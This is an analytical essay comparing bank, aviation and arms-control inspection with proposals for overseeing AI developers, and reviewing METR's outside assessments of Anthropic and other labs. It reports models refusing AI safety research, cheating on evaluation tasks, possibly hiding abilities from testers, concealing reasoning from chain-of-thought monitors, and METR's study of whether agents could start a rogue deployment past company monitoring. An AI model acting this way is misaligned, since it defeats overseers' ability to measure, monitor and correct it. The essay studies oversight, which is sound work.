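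The report is based on interviews, so it can't measure how often examiners gave way or what harm resulted, and it doesn't separate capture from overwork. The Federal Reserve (2010) made a different criticism after reviewing the New York bank's operations in 2009. It praised the staff's handling of the crisis but found that they had managed it by putting off important parts of the supervision of individual banks. A resident team can be present all year and still leave its planned work undone. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found another example in 2014. New York examiners had recognized that they needed to examine a JPMorgan Chase office that went on to lose more than $6 billion in 2012, but they never carried out the examinations they planned.

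Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, where the Fed had offices. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her about seven months into the job because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her account. A court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial, so no court has decided why she lost her job.

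Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of conversations with her colleagues. Extracts that journalists published in 2014 supported Beim's description of a culture in which examiners hesitated to challenge the bank, but they are a selection from one team's meetings, recorded by someone in a dispute with her employer. The dispute does clearly show how many people can stand between a monitor's finding and the principal. If a resident at an AI developer reported only to a supervisor who had to keep on good terms with the company, the resident could be overruled without anyone outside hearing of it. Giving residents the right to file a dissent would at least leave a record for a later reviewer.

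### Silicon Valley Bank: recognising without acting

In 2011 a Federal Reserve official told a Senate subcommittee that better rules would work only if supervisors identified risks early and had them promptly corrected. A senator quoted this statement as a reproach at a 2014 hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*). Supervisors did not do this at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023.

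The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years, and had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published the following month by Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, found that examiners had noticed in 2020, 2021 and 2022 weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. It had 31 open formal findings of all kinds, about three times the average for similar banks.

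Here too, the examiners had not understood how serious the danger was. But by the summer of 2022 they knew enough to lower their rating of the bank's management, and they began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. More than seven months later, the agreement was still not ready. When the run came, customers withdrew over $40 billion in a single day. Detecting the problems a few weeks earlier or later would have made little difference, because the supervisors lost far more time after they had found them.

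Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before drawing a conclusion. The NRC had also wanted more proof before shutting down Davis-Besse. In both cases officials treated delay as the cautious choice, though it let the firm keep running a risk they already suspected. Barr's review was internal, and some of his colleagues objected that it put too much weight on policy changes made before he arrived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO's name since 2004) also concluded in its own preliminary review that supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not escalated them in time.

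Lenders took on more risk when their supervisors left Arkansas and its neighbours in 1983, so bank supervision does have some effect. But extra access would have been the wrong fix at Silicon Valley Bank, where the weak term in the earlier formula was p₅, the chance of action. Supervisors had already listed 31 problems, and a team that found another would have added it to the list. GAO has long argued for fixed triggers that would force supervisors to step in before a bank starts losing money. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a rule that a serious finding still open after, say, 30 days goes automatically to the board and the regulator, and that a more senior person must give written reasons for taking no action.

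### Boeing: checking by the company's own employees

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers. Boeing employees review designs and test results on the FAA's behalf and approve them if they meet the rules. They know the aircraft well and have all the access an outside inspector would want. They answer to the FAA for this work, but Boeing selects them, subject to the FAA's oversight, and pays their salaries. Around 2019, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

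Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months, and its 2020 report describes several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a safety concern and did not pass it on. The report also cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

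Such pressure continued after the crashes. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, and said that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these delegates to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule. The delegate had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The delegates have a stronger conflict of interest than the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, who at least had other clients. An AI developer's safety staff would have the same conflict as the delegates if a law let them certify the developer's models for a regulator.

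The accident of January 2024 had a different cause. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. In September 2023, workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required them to file a record of the removal, and that record would have triggered an inspection once the bolts were back. Nobody filed it, so the inspection never took place, and the cabin wall soon covered the spot where the bolts should have been.

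The chain broke at its first step, because no document existed for an auditor to find. An auditor who starts with the records and checks whether the work matches them can't find work that has no record. To find it, an inspector has to start from the aircraft, by picking an open panel and asking to see the form that authorised someone to open it. A monitor at an AI developer could likewise start from the computers. If a cluster of chips was busy for three weeks in March, the developer should be able to produce the file for the training run, including its safety checks.

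More inspectors would have had only a modest chance of catching this fault, since the plug was open for about a day. The broader problem was easier to find. The Safety Board concluded that Boeing's staff had repeatedly broken the rules on removing parts, and that the FAA, through its audits and enforcement, had failed to identify the pattern in these violations and make Boeing correct it.

Michael Whitaker, who then led the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and set out to increase its inspectors at Boeing and Boeing's main fuselage supplier from about two dozen to 55, so that they could watch the work and talk to the people doing it. The cap probably mattered at least as much as the inspectors, because every month without an increase cost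 Boeing money and only the FAA could raise the limit, which it did in October 2025, to 42 a month. Because the FAA introduced the cap and the extra inspectors together, it is unclear how much of Boeing's progress in between was due to the inspectors.

The FAA has since tried an arrangement that might produce better evidence. It had stripped Boeing of the right to issue final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it partly restored that right, with Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If Boeing can't choose which aircraft comes up in which week, the FAA can compare how many defects each group finds in similar aircraft. If the delegates found far fewer, that would suggest they were missing faults or letting them through. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could likewise take turns reviewing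 routine safety tests.

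## Permanent and visiting inspectors in arms control

Arms-control inspectors work for a rival of the country they inspect, and each side assumes that the other may cheat. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, used both permanent monitors and inspectors who visited at short notice, and gave them different jobs. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. An August 2026 proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies cites the inspections of that era as evidence that rivals can agree to this kind of access.

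### Residents at the gate, visitors at the bases

The treaty's text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), gave each side 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could also monitor the gates of one missile plant in the other's country for the same 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Other inspectors checked each side's initial declarations and watched the missiles being destroyed. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors.

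| | Permanent monitors | Short-notice visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Up to 30 | Up to 10 |
| Time on site | Around the clock for up to 13 years | 24 hours, plus 8 if the host agreed |
| Place | The gates and perimeter of one plant on each side | Declared bases and support sites, but no missile production plants |
| Rights | Weigh and measure large vehicles leaving, X-ray missile containers, look inside eight containers a year | Search any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item |
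| Limits | No entry to the plant | No access to undeclared sites; banned missiles open to outside inspection only |

The Votkinsk plant needed permanent monitors because it was still making a legal missile, the SS-25, that looked like a banned one, the SS-20. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The canister hid one telling difference, the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. Once a railcar had left, its missile could go to any base in the country. Twenty visits of one day each would have put inspectors at the gate for only 5.5% of the year.

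The Soviet Union declared 133 facilities, so stationing 30 inspectors at each would have taken 3,990 people, but the inspection protocol capped each list of approved inspectors at 200. Keeping 30 inspectors at one gate takes 10,950 inspector-days a year, while 20 one-day visits by teams of ten take only 200. Occasional visits also had a reasonable chance of catching a missile base that was back in use, because a base is hard to rebuild and then hide again within a few days.

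Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after landing in the country, and the host had nine hours to get them there. In general, the host could not remove any banned item once an hour had passed, according to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), in which the White House asked the Senate to approve the treaty. Short visits to listed places suited the message's two requirements, that inspections help verify Soviet compliance and that they protect American and allied forces and intelligence sites that the treaty did not cover.

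Visiting inspectors and satellites could also catch a banned missile that got past the resident inspectors at the gate. Some SS-20 bases became SS-25 bases, where a canister might still hide a banned missile. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how visiting inspectors measured the neutrons coming from each canister, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. If a reading differed from the agreed benchmark by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick a canister at random for opening. Satellites covered SS-25 bases that the visitors could not enter. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that six times in the first year, the Soviets had opened the garage roofs and wheeled out the missiles for 12 hours.

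The INF Treaty included the plant at Magna, Utah, mainly to make monitoring reciprocal. The plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, so Soviet inspectors had little to detect. According to FAS, they still monitored a working private factory that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and at first they had only a measuring tape and a fixed rod. If the Soviet Union had stopped making missiles like the SS-25 for a year, both sides would have lost the right to permanent monitors.

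The treaty's residents had less reason to side with the firm than an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays. They were citizens of the inspecting country, which paid for their stay. The host could reject a proposed resident and add comments to a report, but it couldn't remove anything from the report. Colonel George Connell, who helped lead the team at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". An American nurse there described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to request permission a day ahead to go out and always had an escort. Such conditions leave little opportunity for friendships or job offers, though nobody measured whether they prevented capture.

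### What the residents caught and the inspections missed

The most serious dispute at the gates was about how much the Americans could see. They considered their X-ray machine, CargoScan, essential, but it was not ready until January 1990, 18 months after the first inspectors arrived. Until then, their constant presence was a weak check, because they could only measure containers from outside and open eight a year. If 40 missiles had left the plant in a year (an invented figure) and one was banned, the inspectors would have had a one-in-five chance of opening its container.

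Soviet officials then objected to the machine's operating procedures, tape storage and X-ray safety. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they wanted to prevent the machine from recording anything about the missile beyond its dimensions. On 1 March 1990 a missile came out of the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. It stayed in a building under American observation while the two governments discussed the problem. On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the missile was leaving, and it left with two others, all unscanned. The Americans took measurements and had a canister opened, but they had no power to stop the railcars.

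Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of March the machine was working under revised procedures, according to FAS. The residents knew at once that the Soviets were denying them a treaty right, so the first four steps of the detection chain took very little time. The last step took weeks and depended on two governments that both wanted more treaties. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the outcomes of other disputes also often depended more on politics than on technical evidence.

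The inspections missed a larger problem, the SS-23 missiles held by three Eastern European countries. The treaty banned this type of missile, and the United States first learned that these countries had them in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, puts the number at 72, equal to 30% of the SS-23s that the Soviet Union had declared and destroyed. Moscow replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, to countries that had not signed it. The American government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty.

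American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because the United States had a similar one with West Germany. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, so neither more visits nor more people at Votkinsk would have helped. Hafemeister, a former Senate staff member who worked on these treaties, considers the six other violations on the official list militarily insignificant. In most of them, the Soviets had been careless or the two sides had disagreed about procedure.

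The inspections ended in May 2001. The United States announced in 2018 that it would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The resident inspectors had left long before, so this episode can't show whether they would have caught the later breach.

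### How the nuclear agency decides how often to visit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It bases the frequency of its inspections on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. Its traditional goals are to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. These goals are a compromise, since a country that had plutonium in metal form might need only seven to ten days to make a bomb.

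The agency plans for inspectors to be continuously present at large plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, such as Rokkasho in Japan, whenever the plants are operating. As at Votkinsk, the inspectors have to watch the material move, because measuring it afterwards is not accurate enough. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

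Inspectors of AI developers could apply the same rule by asking how soon a breach would cause irreversible harm. Monthly visits could interrupt a forbidden training run that takes three months. But a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte of model weights in a little over two hours, so no schedule of visits could stop the theft. A resident inspector would probably also be too slow without an automated alarm.

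### Whole-Lab Inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes a much more intrusive arrangement for AI. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies to verify an agreement to slow AI development, and in particular a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own. They could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they could not change anything.

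The commentary argues that human inspectors could start work without monitoring technology that can protect secrets and resist tampering by a state, because AI companies already log their experiments, computing jobs and much of what employees do on their screens. It is a reply to people who think such an agreement must wait for that technology. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask whether those jobs were forbidden research. They could also check how long AI agents had worked without supervision and how much a model had improved after its main training. AI tools would help them search the records.

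AI Frontiers makes two further arguments that both governments could accept this. The first is that full access would do them little harm, because spies, hackers and departing employees already carry secrets out of AI companies. The second is that large hidden projects would be hard to build. A few firms make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those firms' sales records with the chips at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any that are missing.

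### How far the treaty's record carries over

The INF record supports the political part of this case. Two governments with nuclear weapons aimed at each other kept inspectors at each other's plants for 13 years, and one of the plants belonged to a private company. The later START treaty on long-range weapons also provided for permanent monitoring at two former Soviet sites and one American site, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The monitoring at Magna also showed that inspectors can begin with simple tools, though the Americans at Votkinsk had to wait until 1990 for the tool they most needed.

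But the treaty's permanent monitors never went inside the plant. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an inspector at the gate of a data centre who counted the chips going in and measured the site's electricity use. The treaty also let each side remove the warhead and guidance system from a missile before inspectors watched its destruction. Even so, an X-ray image caused a crisis because it might show too much. Whole-Lab inspectors would read the code, which is the most sensitive thing an AI company has. An inspector who understands a new training method can take it home, unlike one who measures a missile.

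The claim that secrets already leak is only a partial answer, because an inspector would get nearly all of a company's secrets legally and at once, while a spy gets some of them, at some risk and often late. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, describes American AI companies as often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage, which fits the view that their security is weak. Many of the secrets an inspector would see are commercial, so a government could pass them to its own companies. The INF protocol would not have prevented this, because inspectors needed only their own government's permission to disclose what they learned.

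If a country refused or withdrew access, AI Frontiers suggests that its rival could slow it down by other means, including cyberattacks on training runs. This fallback makes the problem worse, because an inspector who had spent a year reading the code and studying the data centres would know where to aim the attacks. A host country would have to consider this before letting inspectors in. Governments could avoid the foreign threat by placing inspectors only in their own companies, as domestic proposals for permanent supervision would, but that would not verify an agreement between countries.

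It is also harder to prove that software is gone. INF inspectors could confirm that a missile stage was destroyed by watching it burn, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model can't know that no copy exists elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the burden of proving such negative claims among the main challenges for AI agreements. Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on who has a model, because chips are physical and training a new model takes a great many of them.

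The treaty's inspectors missed the SS-23s because they depended on declarations. Counting chips would give AI inspectors a check that the INF negotiators lacked, but the count would have to be accurate. If a country had a million advanced chips and the count could be wrong by 3%, the country could hide 30,000, which might be enough for a large forbidden project. It could also keep chips in a third country, much as the SS-23s were in countries outside the treaty. An agreement would therefore need a right to inspect suspected undeclared sites, and rules for chips held by allies.

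AI inspectors would also have to make harder judgements than arms inspectors. At Votkinsk, a difference of 20 centimetres could separate a legal missile from a banned one. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, says AI inspectors would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, when the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. It also reports that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Underqualified inspectors could read a training log without understanding what it showed, as the residents at Davis-Besse saw the rust without knowing what it meant.

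AI tools might make up for some of this lack of expertise. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use the company's own AI agents to search its records, but a developer that wanted to hide something could then influence both the records and the search. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed their own equipment, and the treaty forbade the Soviets to interfere with it. Inspectors at an AI developer would similarly need a search tool from outside the company, and a way to check the logs against something the company could not easily alter, such as electricity use.

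Negotiators could reduce the exposure by copying the treaty's division of labour. Permanent monitors at data centres would track chips, power and the size of computing jobs without reading any code, and visiting inspectors would examine a few jobs in detail at short notice. That might be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. It would be much less effective against small experiments in automated AI research, because an inspector would have to read the code to know an experiment's purpose.

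## Periodic outside reviews of AI developers

Rival governments have not yet agreed to put inspectors inside each other's AI companies, but outside organisations have been examining AI developers by invitation for several years. They typically spend a few weeks reading documents, questioning staff or testing a model, and then leave. Their reviews can answer three different questions:

- Is the model dangerous?
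- Is the company's argument about the danger sound?
- Did the company do what it promised?

Whether a company followed its safety policy and whether its model is safe are separate questions. A company may skip a test it had promised to run and still have a harmless model, or it may follow its policy exactly and release a dangerous model because the policy's tests are weak.

Outside reviewers have least often asked the third question, whether a company has kept its safety commitments. METR lists ten reviews and tests of named companies' work between October 2025 and November 2026, and none was meant to answer it. In two, reviewers tested models before release. In six, they assessed a company's risk report or test methods, and in the other two they tried to get past a company's internal monitoring.

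### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Five of the ten are reviews of documents in which Anthropic argues that some risk from its models is low. In most of these reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's case and did not make its own.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Risk is low |
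| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk is very low, but several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | Private supplement and correspondence | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence does not establish it |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Internal version of the report only | Risk is low, but the method is questionable |
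| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Private version of the report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Risk was low, but the models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

Anthropic wrote the first of these documents as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR received a draft in August 2025, three months after Opus 4's release, and published its assessment in late October.

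METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. It asked Anthropic to show employees the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic openly called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's.

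One of METR's questions led to a correction. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic searches this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning in this way. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would probably not have found this error from the documents alone.

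METR had to take other answers on trust. For example, it judged whether Opus 4 was much more capable than earlier models partly by relying on Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute, which it could not verify directly. It could compare the redacted and unredacted reports, and it thought the redactions were small and justified.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on 25 February 2026. Six days later, Anthropic sent back a revised report, which led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections, all about the report's evidence or reasoning. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can see what changed. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. A change like that takes longer than revising a report, so someone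 has to check later whether it happened.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR reached its most critical verdict in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were already too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

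METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "less than 50%". Someone who thought the chance was 45% therefore gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk.
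- Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's title and wording may have nudged staff towards ruling the threshold out.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

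METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any public reports of it automating an important field. A reviewer deciding before the release would not have had the second reason, and would have had to ask Anthropic for much better evidence or refuse to agree.

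Anthropic's immediate response was limited. METR expected the company to clarify that one respondent had not answered, and wrote an updated review on that assumption. The update drops one significant and one minor objection but keeps the verdict. In its August risk report, Anthropic did discuss how much AI was speeding up its research, the danger METR thought the company had overlooked. It is unclear whether METR's criticism prompted this.

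### What more access revealed

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

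METR had far more information for the section on automated research. It had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. This work was separate from that of the resident team of six that Anthropic admitted in October, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported.

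METR roughly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and that the main measure behind the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

The extra access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an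 acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

A figure of 1.97 is "not yet" 2, but few readers of the public version would have guessed that it was so close. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who read only the public version could not have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

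Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would show other developers how to go faster too, adding to the risks that worry METR.

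That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a company could also use it to hide evidence that is merely embarrassing. A second reviewer with the same access could tell which kind of evidence was withheld without publishing anything secret. But each extra reviewer adds some risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

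### One review of four companies

A review of a single report can cover only what the company chose to write about. In early 2026, METR tried a broader method with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

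The review had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also provided non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve or block it.

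METR examined each company as a whole, over the same four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. A review of one model at its release could miss the months in which a company may already have used a powerful model internally, as well as problems with a monitoring system that covers several models. Using a common period also stops a company from offering METR only its best month. But the companies had agreed to take part, so they presumably knew roughly when METR would be looking. METR also expected the risk to grow substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

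METR openly acknowledges this pilot's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without explanation before it approved the use of its information, and the public would not have known. If five companies joined such a review and the one with the weakest monitoring left, readers would see a report on only the other four, which would make the industry look safer than it is. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

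METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its choices. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, although these might have put useful pressure on the worst performer. METR stands by its conclusions, and nobody has shown that these choices made them wrong.

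METR depends on the companies for access but not for money, so money does not explain this caution. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. The Gujarat experiment removed both the auditors' financial dependence and the plants' power to choose their auditor, whereas an AI developer can still refuse to invite METR back. A reviewer whom the company had to admit by law would not need to offer a silent exit.

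### Tests before release

A reviewer who tests a model directly does not have to start from the company's argument. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering the model's biological, cyber and software development abilities and the strength of its safeguards. The institute also found that some later Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused such requests much less often. When METR asked why, Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew its objection.

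Outside testers can notice behaviour that a company's assessment missed. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, while measuring how long a task Claude models could complete. The comparison is not rigorous, because METR had changed its test systems and did not look for cheating in the same way each time. But METR included such cheating among its reasons to doubt that Anthropic's own assessment had found everything.

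Even direct tests depend partly on what the company says. A model will look weaker than it is if the company has trained it to hide an ability, or knows how to get better results and doesn't tell the testers. Unlike an inspector weighing a missile, a tester who gets a low score needs to know whether the company could have obtained a higher one. For this reason, METR asked OpenAI to complete a similar checklist of assumptions when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025.

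An outside review can also come too late. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before public release does not adequately manage the risks, because a model can already be dangerous while the company is using it internally. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June. An outsider who tested such a model just before general release would have done so about four months after Anthropic got it. The test would still help protect the public, but it could not prevent sabotage inside Anthropic or theft of the weights during those months.

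### Whether the company kept its promises

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent outsider assess whether a developer is following its own safety policy. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks include the expense, the risk of leaks, and damage to the company's reputation if the reviewer finds a breach, though the prospect of that damage also gives developers a reason to keep their promises. Homewood and colleagues set out a range of options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who should do the review, what evidence reviewers should see, what they should publish, and when reviews should take place.

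METR asked whether the survey of 16 employees showed that the risk was low. A compliance reviewer would instead have asked what Anthropic's policy required it to do before deciding, who decided, and whether they did so before or after staff began using the model. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of this kind, but it covers only procedural commitments.

Some promises are too vague for anyone to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. An auditor can confirm that a company published a report by 1 August, but has to settle a scientific dispute before checking a promise to keep catastrophic risk low.

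METR's reviews have touched on compliance a few times. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its policy related to sabotage. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the company complied, because staff may miss a breach or keep quiet about it. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

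The reviews of November 2026 came closer to checking whether a developer had kept its safety commitments. Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Crossing the threshold does not break a promise unless Anthropic then fails to do what the policy requires. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. Outsiders had helped establish the facts, but Anthropic would still apply its rules to them itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have ordered an external review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

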